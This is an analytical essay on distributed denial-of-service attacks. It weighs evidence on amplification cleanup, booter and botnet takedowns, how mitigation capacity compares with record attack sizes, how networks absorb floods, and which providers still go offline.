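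NTP was unusually easy to fix because operators could switch off monlist without losing anything they needed, and because the attack traffic was large enough to hurt the networks that hosted the servers, which gave operators their own reason to act. Czyz and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall was due to the notification campaign. Professionally managed servers seem to have been repaired faster than home machines, since home machines' share of the servers still vulnerable doubled. The number of vulnerable servers fell by 97 percent in North America and 63 percent in South America.

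The same people had publicized open DNS servers for about a year, and that pool had barely shrunk from its peak of 33.9 million. Many of these servers were devices on customers' premises, which are much harder to update or replace. Attackers also used the remaining NTP servers more heavily, with the average one sending victims about ten times as many packets as before. The cleanup could not stop floods that did not need amplifiers, such as Mirai's record attack in 2016.

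### Blocking forged addresses

A more general remedy is source address validation, in which a network checks outgoing packets and drops any with a return address that does not belong to it. If every network did this, reflection attacks would stop working, no matter which protocol attackers used. Engineers have recommended it since around 2000.

Networks have little incentive to filter forged packets out of their outgoing traffic, because the benefit goes mainly to potential victims elsewhere. For *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues tested networks with software that volunteers ran on their own connections. The software sent packets with forged addresses and checked whether they arrived. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks let them out, and the researchers found no measurable improvement over the previous decade. They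 had also sent 1,877 private warnings to networks that failed. The rate of repair did not drop when they stopped, so they concluded that the warnings had made no measurable difference. Networks that had publicly committed to filtering through a voluntary scheme called MANRS were no more likely than others to do it. Luckie and colleagues think that only equipment makers can reach the remaining networks, by switching filtering on by default.

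Reflection-amplification attacks fell in 2021 and 2022, and Netscout credited a 17 percent drop in 2022 to a joint effort by network operators to trace and stop forged traffic. This is plausible because Labovitz's results suggest that a few hosting providers may be responsible for much of the forgery, and operators can put pressure on them. But Hiesgen and colleagues found that the attacks increased again during 2023 at four of their five observation points. Either the effort became less effective or something else had caused much of the earlier fall.

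More recent evidence is patchy. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.6 percent of the networks visible in internet routing take part in MANRS. CAIDA, the research center that runs the volunteer tests, publishes monthly results for the United States and Canada. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* lists no networks that had stopped letting forged packets out, while its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* lists six. One of the six had first failed the test in September 2016, more than nine years earlier. *Martians Among Us* (2025) compared 84 measurements and found a growing number of networks passing on packets with private or reserved source addresses, which should not appear on the public internet. The measurements could not show whether the same networks would also pass other forged addresses.

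Even perfect validation would leave botnets like Aisuru able to attack, because a hijacked camera can flood a victim from its real address.

### Closing rental services

Police have repeatedly cracked down on booters, so researchers can compare attack counts before and after. In December 2018 an international operation seized the domains of fifteen booters. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one service had already registered a spare domain, which was among the million most popular websites three days later. The servers that the booters used as reflectors probably stayed online throughout, and attack numbers recovered within weeks.

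A larger campaign began on December 14, 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Thirteen more domains followed in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good data, because some of the researchers worked with the police and hosted the warning page that visitors to the seized sites saw. Of the 48 services in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within about a day. All the services in the second wave came back, after a median of two days. But the reopened sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals, and some operators gave up. One tried to sell the booter's source code, and another advertised for freelance programming work.

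Vu and colleagues used weekly attack counts from two honeypot systems, Netscout and the booters' own published totals. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect from the existing trend and the time of year, then tested whether the actual number was lower after each wave. They report that the first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent for six weeks at most. Converting their published coefficients into percentages gives a somewhat wider range, from 13 percent in the booters' own totals to 43 percent in one honeypot system. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets.

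The true effect of the first wave may be even smaller, because the wave began just before Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway. Two of the four datasets recorded a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. Hiesgen and colleagues, whose data cover both waves, found no lasting effect on reflection-amplification attacks either.

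A cheaper method may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people searching for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries kept increasing, but the difference disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

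Six weeks is a short time if the goal is to reduce the number of attacks permanently, but the researchers have a more modest goal. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), their Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, says it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers. This has little bearing on the record peaks, since most booters cannot generate anything close to a terabit per second.

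### Did the botnet takedown of 2026 work?

The largest attacks come from botnets, and on March 19, 2026 the US Justice Department, with Canada and Germany, acted against four of them: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices. Investigators seized domains and virtual servers that the operators used to send commands. Cloudflare's count of attacks above 1 Tbps fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggested the fall was "possibly" a result of the action. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) repeated this explanation but changed "possibly" to "likely".

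The first quarter's figure makes this explanation much weaker. Cloudflare did not publish it separately, but it counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, and subtracting the second quarter's count leaves 130 for January to March.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 Tbps | All network-layer attacks | Share above 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | 10.0 million | 1 in 77,000 |
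| Second | 805 | 13.2 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| Third | 251 | 18.2 million | 1 in 73,000 |

The takedown came twelve days before the end of the first quarter, and the number of very large attacks rose sixfold in the second. April, the first full month after the takedown, had the most attack traffic of any month in the half-year. If the seizures had removed most of the attackers' capacity, the second quarter should have been quiet. The number of very large attacks fell in the third quarter but was still almost twice that of the first. The second quarter therefore looks like the exception, and its spike needs more explanation than the later decline.

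Other botnets may have taken over the devices. On January 2, the security firm Synthient had disclosed the flaw behind Kimwolf's rapid spread. According to KrebsOnSecurity, this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several new botnets then copied its methods and competed for the same devices. Seizing a command server does not repair infected devices, so the takedown may have left many for these rivals to take over. After an earlier US takedown in August 2025, Nokia saw devices join other botnets within days.

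Amplification could also explain why attacks above 1 Tbps rose and fell. CLDAP amplification attacks followed the same pattern, surging in the second quarter and nearly vanishing in the third. Cloudflare did not report which methods the largest attacks used, so the match could be a coincidence. The pattern could also come from a few busy attackers who launched several hundred large attacks in one quarter and then stopped.

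The takedown could still have helped, since the second quarter might have been worse without it and an operation that includes arrests can have delayed effects. KrebsOnSecurity later reported that the suspected Kimwolf operator faced criminal charges in Canada and the United States, which might explain a summer decline better than the seizures do. Three quarterly totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but weekly counts that include the method of each large attack might be.

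Comparing 2026 with the previous year does not show whether the takedown caused the decline. Cloudflare counted 1,304 "hyper-volumetric" attacks in the third quarter of 2025, according to Expert Insights' *Global DDoS Attacks Hit 8.3 Million In Q3 2025*. If all of these were above 1 Tbps, most of the decline came before the takedown. But Cloudflare also uses the term for attacks below 1 Tbps that exceed a billion packets per second, so the 2025 and 2026 counts may not be comparable.

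The total number of attacks kept growing as the largest ones became rarer, but Cloudflare's report describes this growth inconsistently. Its summary says that short attacks below 1 Gbps "surged by 208%", while attacks above 1 Tbps fell by 69 percent. The body of the report instead gives 208 percent as the increase in all network-layer attacks since the third quarter of 2025. Cloudflare's earlier data support the body. It counted 8.3 million attacks of all kinds in that quarter, and 71 percent of them, or about 5.9 million, were at the network layer. The later count of 18.2 million network-layer attacks is about 208 percent higher.

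The mislabeling barely affects the size of the increase, since 98 percent of the attacks were below 1 Gbps. The mismatched periods matter more, because the 208 percent covers a year and the 69 percent covers a quarter. The total rose by 38 percent from the second quarter to the third.

Cloudflare had suggested that another police action, Operation PowerOFF, might explain the decline in traffic after April. In that operation, 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 booter users and took down 53 domains. But the short, frequent attacks that Cloudflare considers typical of booters still increased. If the operation did reduce the number of attacks, that effect had gone by the third quarter, which is roughly what one would expect from the study of the 2022 seizures.

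Household devices also remained a major source. Cloudflare attributed 57 petabytes of August's attack traffic to Mirai and its descendants. It called this 46.5 percent of the quarter's network-layer total, but 57 petabytes is 21 percent of the total given in the same report. Even the lower share is large for a ten-year-old family of botnets.

### From software flaws to larger floods

A single way of reaching devices inside home networks let Kimwolf grow quickly. At the per-device rates calculated for Aisuru, a flaw that gave an attacker another million devices would add roughly 8 to 31 Tbps of attack traffic. The record attack size grew by that much in total from 2004 to sometime in 2025. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, attackers could enlarge their botnets without improving how they flood a target.

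Defenders can search for the same flaws, but finding them may not help much in this market. Owners may have no patch to install even when a flaw is known. Nokia blames supply chains in which no company takes responsibility for the flaw, and manufacturers that quietly disable updates to save on support costs. Disclosure can also help attackers. Synthient's disclosure slowed one botnet but gave the operators of rival botnets a method to copy.

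Making flaws easier to find may have a smaller effect, because attackers already have plenty of old flaws that will never be fixed. Mirai spread mainly by trying factory-set passwords, which required no new discovery. Botnets also compete for devices, so a new way into a camera that one botnet already controls moves the camera to another botnet without adding to the total number of captured devices. Easier flaw-finding would matter most if it opened up kinds of devices that attackers could not reach before, as Kimwolf's method did. KrebsOnSecurity's account of how the four botnets grew does not mention AI. Nokia describes automated attacks that change method in response to the defender, but that automation directs machines an attacker already has.

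## Has mitigation capacity grown as fast as the attacks?

Cloudflare's stated capacity rose from 15 Tbps in September 2017 to 500 Tbps in April 2026, a factor of 33. Over the same period the record attack grew by a factor of 13, measured from the 2.5 Tbps flood that Google absorbed in September 2017. Google didn't disclose that flood until 2020, and without it the factor is 50. Cloudflare's capacity therefore roughly kept pace with the record attack, but the ratio of capacity to attack size peaked in 2024 and has since fallen by more than two-thirds.

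No published study appears to have compared mitigation capacity with record attack peaks. The ratios and growth rates below are new calculations from those peaks and companies' capacity announcements. The companies do not give these figures themselves.

### Cloudflare's headroom

Cloudflare's reported capacity grew from 15 Tbps in September 2017 (Cloudflare, 2017) to 500 Tbps in April 2026 (Cloudflare, *500 Tbps of capacity*, 2026). In between, the company reported 30 Tbps for the first quarter of 2019 (Cloudflare, 2019), 100 Tbps in September 2021, when it announced its expansion to 250 cities, and over 300 Tbps in a 2024 post about its free plan. It repeated the 500 Tbps figure in its report for the third quarter of 2026.

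The table compares each figure with the largest attack publicly known at about that date and the largest now known to have happened by the end of that year. For 2019, the largest publicly known attack was one of 1.7 Tbps that Netscout reported in March 2018. *21 Years of Distributed Denial-of-Service* (Osterweil, Stavrou and Zhang, 2020) reproduces Netscout's chart of it.

| Date | Stated capacity | Record known then | Headroom ratio | Largest attack known now | Headroom ratio |
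|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 15 Tbps | 0.623 Tbps | 24 | 2.5 Tbps | 6 |
| Early 2019 | 30 Tbps | 1.7 Tbps | 18 | 2.5 Tbps | 12 |
| September 2021 | 100 Tbps | 2.5 Tbps | 40 | 3.47 Tbps | 29 |
| 2024 | 300 Tbps | 3.8 Tbps | 79 | 5.6 Tbps | 54 |
| April 2026 | 500 Tbps | 31.4 Tbps | 16 | 31.4 Tbps | 16 |

The answer depends on the start date. Between 2017 and 2026, the ratio of mitigation capacity to attack size fell from 24 to 16 based on the attacks known at the time, but rose from 6 to 16 when including attacks that became known later. Between 2019 and 2026, it changed much less on either measure. It fell by about half between 2021 and 2026, and by 70 to 80 percent between 2024 and 2026.

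The lower ratio better reflects how safe Cloudflare was in 2017, because whoever sent 2.5 Tbps to Google could have sent it to Cloudflare instead. The latest ratio could also be too high. If some company has absorbed an attack four times the size of the public record without disclosing it, as Google had in 2017, Cloudflare's current ratio is 4.

The 31.4 Tbps attack also came about five months before Cloudflare announced 500 Tbps of capacity. Cloudflare's capacity on the day was presumably between 300 and 500 Tbps, or 10 to 16 times the size of the attack.

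Cloudflare's figures are slightly inconsistent. Cloudflare (2021) said that external capacity had grown 3.5 times since the start of 2020, which implies a starting capacity of about 29 Tbps, slightly less than the company had announced for early 2019. Either expansion stalled for most of a year or the company changed what it counted. The discrepancy matters little compared with the swings in the table.

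Those swings come almost entirely from the attackers. Cloudflare's capacity grew by roughly 40 to 60 percent a year in every interval, while the record attack grew slowly from 2017 to 2024 and then more than fivefold in one year. A defender that cannot expand that quickly has to build spare capacity in advance. A defender that started 2025 with three times the capacity of the record attack and expanded by 40 percent would have ended the year with less capacity than the new record.

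If the record attack grew 5.6-fold every year, as it did in 2025, while Cloudflare's capacity grew by 40 percent a year, the ratio of capacity to record attack, which is now 16, would fall to 1 in two years. In 2026, though, the record seems not to have grown.

### Thinner margins before 2017

The evidence for earlier years shows how well Cloudflare's network withstood attacks, not its total capacity. The network had 23 data centers in March 2013, according to *The DDoS That Knocked Spamhaus Offline (And How We Mitigated It)* (2013), by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's co-founder and chief executive. It withstood the attack on Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes lists of servers used by spammers. Traffic from that attack reached 120 Gbps at Cloudflare's own network. Less than a year later, a larger flood slowed parts of the network in Europe, Prince told SC Magazine (*CloudFlare fights off massive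 NTP reflection DDoS attack*, 2014).

Cloudflare also sometimes removed a customer from its network when an attack grew large enough to affect others, as it admitted in *Unmetered Mitigation*, the September 2017 post that announced the end of this practice. The threshold depended partly on the customer's plan. Removals had become rarer over the four years before the post.

A company with plenty of spare capacity wouldn't need to do this, so Cloudflare's effective margin was probably thin around 2013 and grew over the next four years. A capacity series that started earlier would probably show a larger gain for the defense.

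### Akamai and the problem of what to count

Akamai, another large protection company, reports the capacity dedicated to its Prolexic scrubbing centers separately from that of its much larger network, which delivers websites and video.

Akamai's *Prolexic Routed Product Brief* listed 8 Tbps of dedicated capacity in May 2022. That October, Akamai announced an expansion to 20 Tbps, with new centers opening into 2023. By August 2026, its product page listed "20+ Tbps" of dedicated defense and more than 1,000 Tbps for the whole network.

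| Date | What Akamai counted | Capacity | Record attack | Headroom ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Dedicated defense | 8 Tbps | 3.47 Tbps | 2.3 |
| October 2022 | Dedicated defense, planned | 20 Tbps | 3.47 Tbps | 5.8 |
| August 2026 | Dedicated defense | 20+ Tbps | 31.4 Tbps | 0.6 |
| August 2026 | Whole network | 1,000+ Tbps | 31.4 Tbps | 32 |

The row for dedicated capacity implies that Akamai could not absorb the record attack in its scrubbing centers, while the row for total capacity gives it twice Cloudflare's headroom. Akamai argued in the 2022 announcement that dedicated capacity is the better indicator, because the total also has to carry ordinary traffic. By that measure, its defense has fallen behind the attacks. Dedicated capacity may have grown somewhat beyond the 20 in "20+", and Akamai might be able to use part of its larger network in an emergency. But dedicated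 capacity would have to be at least 57 percent above the stated figure to equal the record.

Cloudflare has no separate scrubbing centers, so its 500 Tbps total is more comparable to the larger of Akamai's two figures than to the smaller one, 20 Tbps.

### What a total leaves out

Cloudflare defines its 500 Tbps as the combined capacity of every port that connects its network to other networks, in more than 330 cities. Customers' traffic uses some of that capacity, but Cloudflare says only that it takes up "a fraction" at peak, and calls the rest its "DDoS budget". Most of the incoming capacity, which a flood would use, is probably idle.

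The location of the ports is a bigger problem. A network holds up only if every site can take the part of the attack that arrives there, so the site closest to its limit determines the real margin:

effective headroom = the smallest value, over all sites, of (spare incoming capacity at the site ÷ attack traffic arriving there)

Suppose a company has ten sites, each with 2 Tbps of spare capacity, and faces a 4 Tbps attack. Its headroom ratio is 5. If half the infected devices are near one site, that site receives 2 Tbps and has no spare capacity left, so the effective headroom is 1. The other nine sites are using only 11 percent of their spare capacity.

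Cloudflare's capacity averages about 1.5 Tbps per city. Spread evenly, the record attack would have brought 95 Gbps to each city, about 6 percent of that average. But if just 5 percent of the attack had arrived at one city with average capacity, it would have filled every port there. Large cities presumably have much more capacity than the average, and Cloudflare's network survived, so the traffic must have been distributed in a way the network could handle. Yoachimik reported that 477 data centers in 293 locations helped defend against the 7.3 Tbps attack of May 2025, an average of 25 Gbps per location, though the busiest must have received more.

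Cloudflare can move traffic between cities once it has arrived. In the company's example, when traffic surges into Portland, internal links carry it on to Seattle, Denver or San Jose. This helps when Portland's servers are overloaded, but not when the ports into Portland are full, because the traffic has to get in before Cloudflare can move it.

Attackers can also target the networks in front of the defender, as they did in the later stages of the Spamhaus attack. Prince (2013), in *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet*, explains that the attackers stopped targeting Cloudflare's shared address, which spread their traffic over all its sites, and concentrated the load on the last network before Cloudflare. Cloudflare's bandwidth suppliers filtered the flood at their borders, which pushed it back to the largest carriers. One of these carriers reported more than 300 Gbps, and several became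 congested, mainly in Europe. The attackers also hit the exchange points where networks meet, and some of Cloudflare's users in London had intermittent problems. More total capacity at Cloudflare would not have prevented this.

Cloudflare has since become less dependent on intermediaries. It reported in 2021 that only 30 percent of its newly added capacity was transit, meaning connections through a carrier that Cloudflare pays to reach the rest of the internet. The other 70 percent connected directly to other networks, over private links or at exchange points.

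The headroom ratio also compares capacity with only one attack at a time. The 31.4 Tbps flood was one of more than 5,000 attacks that Cloudflare blocked that day. Most attacks are far smaller, but two record-sized floods at once would halve the ratio.

### How a network absorbs a flood automatically

Cloudflare's description of the 31.4 Tbps attack, together with its older engineering posts, shows what happens to the packets:

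1. Anycast sends each infected device's packets to a nearby data center.
2. Inside the data center, the network divides the packets among many servers. Majkowski, in *Meet Gatebot*, explains that every one of these servers can filter traffic, so each server that Cloudflare adds for ordinary business also adds to its defenses.
3. On each server, a small program checks packets as they reach the network card, before the operating system does its usual work on them. It drops any packet that matches a blocking rule.
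4. A second program samples the incoming traffic, makes a table of the heaviest sources of load and sends it to every other server in the data center. Since all the servers then have the same data, they reach the same decision about what to block.
5. When the second program detects an attack pattern, it creates a new blocking rule. The server applies the rule at once, and copies reach every other data center within seconds.
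6. The surviving packets go to a load balancer, which passes them to servers that are working normally. For companies that route their whole network through Cloudflare, another program tracks connections and drops packets that don't belong to a real one.

The attack lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems didn't page an engineer, who would barely have had time to open the alert. In the 2018 attack on GitHub, by contrast, the protection service received an automatic alert within ten minutes of the start, according to Cloudflare. Ninety-six percent of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare counted in the third quarter of 2026 ended in under ten minutes.

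A service that diverts traffic only after an attack begins is at a particular disadvantage. In *No Scrubs*, Cloudflare's 2017 case against scrubbing centers, Graham-Cumming noted that many of them worked this way, so customers typically went down before filtering began. At the other extreme, Cloudflare says its staff discovered one 2025 attack campaign only while preparing a quarterly report.

Automation does not replace capacity. If a new rule took five seconds to reach the servers, a seventh of a 35-second flood would arrive before it. Even a perfect rule acts only after a packet has crossed the port into the data center, so the software saves processor time but does not relieve the incoming links. Cloudflare acknowledges in its own account that the automation does not work without enough ports.

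The software also has to recognize an attack correctly, which has become harder to do because some legitimate traffic now resembles one. AI crawlers and agents make more than 4 percent of web page requests on Cloudflare's network. The crawlers fetch everything a page links to as fast as they can, and the company calls telling them apart from attacks "a real engineering problem". A mistaken rule that reached every data center within seconds could block real visitors across the network.

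### Growth of the internet

A larger internet gives defenders more bandwidth and computing power, as Menscher argued in a 2020 post that seems to be the closest thing to a published comparison of attacks and defenses. Attacks were growing exponentially, but so was the internet. After allowing for the internet's expected growth, Menscher found the results "less concerning, though still problematic". The post gives no figures for that growth, so readers can't check how much of the increase in attacks it offset.

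Traffic at one large carrier gives a rough idea of more recent growth. Arelion's *A connectivity milestone* reports that traffic at the edge of the company's network took 30 years, from 1993 to 2023, to reach 100 Tbps. It then doubled to 200 Tbps in two and a half years, growing about 32 percent a year. Between 2023 and 2025, the largest attack on record went from being equivalent to 3.5 percent of Arelion's traffic to 16 percent.

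This result is much less reassuring than Menscher's, but the period it covers ends just after the biggest jump in the series. Arelion is also only one carrier, and traffic is not the same as capacity. Still, the result shows that the internet's general growth did not offset the 2025 surge. Cloudflare absorbed the surge because it had built far more capacity than it needed.

Attackers benefit from faster connections too, but the shared links on the way to the target limit how much of their traffic arrives. An engineer at another large internet company wrote to Prince in 2013 that defenders need to prepare only for the largest attack that the internet can deliver without massive damage to others. On this view, attacks and defenses should grow together over the long run because both depend on the same links, though larger attacks would still harm others whose links fill up first.

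### Is attack capacity easier to gain?

In a July 2020 article, Osterweil, Stavrou and Zhang, of George Mason University and the University of California, Los Angeles, argue that growth has not made the internet safer. They write that "it has always been easier to gain attack capacity than defensive capacity", and that the gap between the two sides' costs is growing.

They agree that raw attack sizes are not very informative. A gigabit attack was staggering in 2000 only because it rivaled the capacity of the infrastructure at the time. But they think attacks look worrying even when compared with capacity. Carriers and protection companies reach totals in terabits by adding up many smaller links, and no single entrance to the network can take that much. If the filtering happens at a few central sites, other networks have to carry the flood there, and their customers suffer. Filters must often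 look deep inside packets to tell attack traffic from real traffic, which takes a lot of computation, and more still when the traffic is encrypted. They also cite an estimate that attackers could generate reflection attacks about a hundred times larger than the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system.

Part of this argument was already out of date for the biggest networks. Osterweil and colleagues wrote that large carriers' total capacity "may approach, and in some cases achieve," terabits per second, but Cloudflare had announced 30 Tbps the year before. Their criticism of central scrubbing applies much less to a network that filters at hundreds of sites, close to the source of the traffic. They were right that a network's total capacity overstates what one site can absorb, and that many providers had less capacity than the largest attacks could fill.

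The claim about ease is harder to dismiss, and events since 2020 partly support it. Attackers raised the record more than fivefold in a year by taking over other people's devices. Cloudflare took about four and a half years, from September 2021 to April 2026, to increase its capacity fivefold, because it had to install equipment and arrange connections all over the world. Attackers can evidently gain capacity faster, but defenders can still have enough if they start far enough ahead, as Cloudflare did. The slow growth in attacks in the years before 2025 also gave defenders time to build.

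### What each side pays

Attackers pay very little for bandwidth. The early wave of the Spamhaus attack sent 75 Gbps of traffic to Cloudflare, and Prince estimated that the attackers needed about 0.75 Gbps of their own. More than 30,000 misconfigured DNS servers supplied the rest.

A traditional scrubbing company has to buy specialized equipment and enough bandwidth for the largest attack it expects, and most of this sits idle between attacks. Cloudflare (2016) argued that such companies saw no reason to build much more capacity than they needed for the largest attack they had already seen. It conceded that attackers have a cost advantage over these companies, which buy expensive equipment while attackers use hacked devices. Many providers covered the cost by charging victims more after a large attack. Cloudflare was describing its competitors and had an incentive to make their position look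 bad, but on this point it agrees with Osterweil and colleagues.

Cloudflare's own costs work differently because of how it buys bandwidth. Its carriers charge monthly for either inbound or outbound traffic, whichever is greater. They bill at the 95th percentile, ignoring the busiest 5 percent of the month and charging for the highest level in the rest.

Suppose Cloudflare normally sends 100 Gbps through a carrier and receives 20, and pays for the larger figure, 100. If an attack adds 70 Gbps of incoming traffic, the incoming total rises to 90, and the bill does not change even if the attack lasts all month. If an attack adds 200 Gbps, incoming traffic exceeds outgoing, but the bill stays the same as long as this happens for less than 5 percent of the month, which is 36 hours in a 30-day month.

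One more attack costs a defender like Cloudflare almost nothing in bandwidth, and the same is true of the botnet operator's costs. The defender's main expense is building the network, and customers who want fast websites pay for much of that. The advantage would weaken if attacks became both long and larger than Cloudflare's normal outbound traffic.

The company's accounts are consistent with this explanation. Cloudflare's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2019), the filing for its stock-market listing, reports that quarterly revenue rose by 247 percent between early 2016 and mid-2019, while the direct cost of providing its services rose by 146 percent. The direct cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell by about 29 percent while capacity at least doubled. The company kept 77 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs. It still lost $87.2 million in 2018 after other expenses such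 as sales and research. The filing doesn't separate the cost of DDoS defense from that of Cloudflare's other products.

Osterweil and colleagues cite a figure of $1.94 billion for what customers worldwide spent on DDoS mitigation in 2018. There seems to be no comparable total for attackers, so nobody can calculate how many dollars of defense each dollar of attack requires. Attackers almost certainly spent much less. The best evidence that defenders can afford the difference is that Cloudflare has included unlimited protection in every plan, even the free one, since 2017, while its capacity grew 33-fold.

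When Cloudflare introduced that policy, it predicted that similar default protection from the rest of the industry "would largely end DDoS attacks for good". Nine years later, its network was still blocking more than 8,000 attacks an hour.

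## Who still goes offline?

Whether a site goes offline now depends less on the size of the attack than on who protects the site. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes two attacks on its own website. In 2016, a flood of 620 Gbps took the site offline for nearly four days. In May 2025, Google's protection service absorbed a flood of 6.35 Tbps, ten times as large. Yet in July 2026, an attack from only a few thousand internet addresses kept a small hosting company offline for 24 hours.

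Nobody appears to publish a count of the hours that services lose to DDoS attacks, so the damage test has to rely on individual cases. Andriani (2026) argues in *If it looks like a DDoS attack* that companies prefer to report an attack as a "technical issue", because regulators, investors and customers will ask how it got through. Andriani, who runs a firm that sells DDoS testing, suspects that attacks caused the outages at Microsoft, several US banks and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in November 2026, but the evidence is weak. Microsoft and Chase said their outages were not attacks. Officials saw no sign of an attack at the FAA and blamed a new router that made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, though the FAA's administrator said this did not fully explain the failure. The router's rate of at most 250 attempts a second is tiny compared with a deliberate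 flood. Andriani's point about incentives is still plausible, and it suggests that published cases understate the damage.

### Outages from 2000 to 2026

In February 2000 attackers made Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and CNN unreachable, in some cases for hours. According to Corero's *2026 Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), nobody had built a defense specifically against denial-of-service attacks in the late 1990s, and a victim could only call its internet provider. Dedicated equipment and scrubbing services appeared over the following decade.

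The attack on Dyn, which ran DNS servers for other companies' websites, came in two waves on October 21, 2016. By Dyn's account, they lasted from 11:10 to 13:20 UTC and from 15:50 to 17:00, a total of three hours and twenty minutes. APNIC's *A quick look at the attack on Dyn* (2016) lists Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and PayPal among the services that had problems, although the attackers were targeting Dyn rather than those services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dyn Issues Statement on 'Sophisticated, Highly-distributed' DDoS Attack* reports Dyn's statement that it never had a network-wide outage. But during the second wave, Cloudflare saw errors at its data centers almost everywhere outside China.

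The record attack of 2018, on GitHub, did much less harm. GitHub's *February 28th DDoS Incident Report* (2018) lists five minutes of downtime and four more of intermittent service. The attack peaked at 1.35 Tbps, and GitHub moved its traffic to Akamai, according to Security Affairs. TechSpot reports that an attack on GitHub in 2015 lasted most of a weekend.

The hosting company that went offline for 24 hours in 2026 was Tornado VPS, which describes the attack in its *July 2026 DDoS Retrospective* (2026). An email demanded payment, and an hour later the flood filled the connection into the company's network. Tornado VPS called its internet provider, much as a victim in the late 1990s would have done. The provider switched on automatic filtering, which blocked some of the traffic but not enough. The next day one of the provider's senior engineers helped write a modest number of firewall rules,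 and service returned, though the attack disrupted it for another five and a half hours. Many customers could not find out what was happening because the company's website, email and DNS all ran on the same network. The outage was the company's longest in at least a decade, and the company blames a "low-level threat actor" who probably hired a booter.

Larger providers went down too. In August 2026, a flood of 500 to 600 Gbps hit the Swiss host Nine, several times the capacity of its external links. Netzwoche's *DDoS-Angriff mit bis zu 600 Gbit/s hat Nine-Netzwerk überlastet* (2026) reports that customers at times could not reach their applications or Nine's support system. One interruption lasted 67 minutes, according to Pingoru's *nine incident* (2026). The South African provider 123NET (2026) reported about 18 hours of disruption in February 2026. SC Media's *Cyberattack disrupts internet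 service for 23 Maine towns* (2026) reports that an attack on Tidewater Telecom disrupted service in at least 23 towns, and that service took about two days to return to near normal.

The longest of these disruptions is also the hardest to interpret. Customers of SkyNet, a provider in St. Petersburg, were still reporting problems a week after an attack began on October 6 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian internet provider SkyNet reports outages after cyberattack claimed by Ukrainian hackers*). SkyNet blamed a DDoS attack, but the hackers said they had also disabled more than 15,000 network devices. If they did, the DDoS attack was only part of the cause.

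Among the cases with a published size, the larger attacks mostly did less damage:

| Peak attack size | Target | Time offline |
|---|---|---|
| 29.6 Tbps | Test server, October 2025 | Hardly anyone noticed |
| 6.35 Tbps | KrebsOnSecurity, May 2025 | None reported |
| 1.35 Tbps | GitHub, February 2018 | 5 minutes, then 4 of intermittent service |
| 620 Gbps | KrebsOnSecurity, 2016 | Nearly four days |
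| 500 to 600 Gbps | Nine, August 2026 | On and off over two days |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the largest attack did no harm because the attackers aimed it at a server built to measure floods. But the flood that took Nine offline in 2026 was slightly smaller than the one that set a record in 2016.

### Providers whose own customers sent the traffic

The botnet behind that test, Aisuru, did cause outages in the autumn of 2025, mostly at companies that host servers for the game Minecraft. TCPShield, which protects more than 50,000 of these servers, went down briefly on September 28. On October 8 it received more than 15 Tbps, and its upstream provider, OVH, then dropped it as a customer. The attacks had been congesting OVH's links in Miami for weeks. Robert Coelho, who has long protected game servers, told KrebsOnSecurity that many providers were going down several times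 a day. He estimated that a defender now needed to spend at least $1 million a month on network capacity alone.

The floods also disrupted the networks they came from. *ASERT Threat Summary* (Dobbins, 2025), a Netscout advisory, reports significant disruption at several broadband providers when infected devices in customers' homes sent out more than 1.5 Tbps. Some floods exceeded 4 billion packets per second and caused line cards in large routers to fail, which also cut off uninvolved customers. The advisory does not name the providers or give durations. In one attack on TCPShield, an engineer saw 500 Gbps arrive from Comcast's network alone, though Comcast said its network was handling the traffic.

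Most providers had prepared for incoming floods, but many had no way to suppress outgoing ones. More capacity at the target doesn't help these providers, because the congestion starts inside their own networks. A headroom ratio doesn't capture this damage, because the target can absorb the whole attack while other customers on the networks it comes from lose their connections.

### The size of ordinary attacks

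Very few attacks come close to the record. In the third quarter of 2026, 98 percent of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked stayed under 1 Gbps. In the first half of the year, nearly 97 percent stayed under 500 Mbps. But Cloudflare estimates that even 100 Mbps can overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 Gbps can take most unprotected data centers offline.

Other companies see a similar pattern. Vercara's median attack in February 2026 was 0.21 Gbps, so the record of 31.4 Tbps was about 150,000 times as large. Its average attack was much larger than the median, at 3.96 Gbps, because a few large attacks pulled the average up. Corero found that 96 percent of attacks in 2025 were under 10 Gbps. Of the attacks below 1 Gbps, a third were under 100 Mbps, small enough that many organizations would mistake them for normal fluctuations in traffic.

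An unprotected server that fails at 100 Mbps was no safer when the largest recorded attack was 5.6 Tbps than when it was 31.4 Tbps. Its owner should care more about how often small attacks come and whether they return. Corero reports that 30.5 percent of attacks were followed by another within a week. It also reports 12.3 attacks per customer per day. At that rate, a customer would almost certainly be attacked again within a week, so Corero presumably counts repeats by address rather than by customer.

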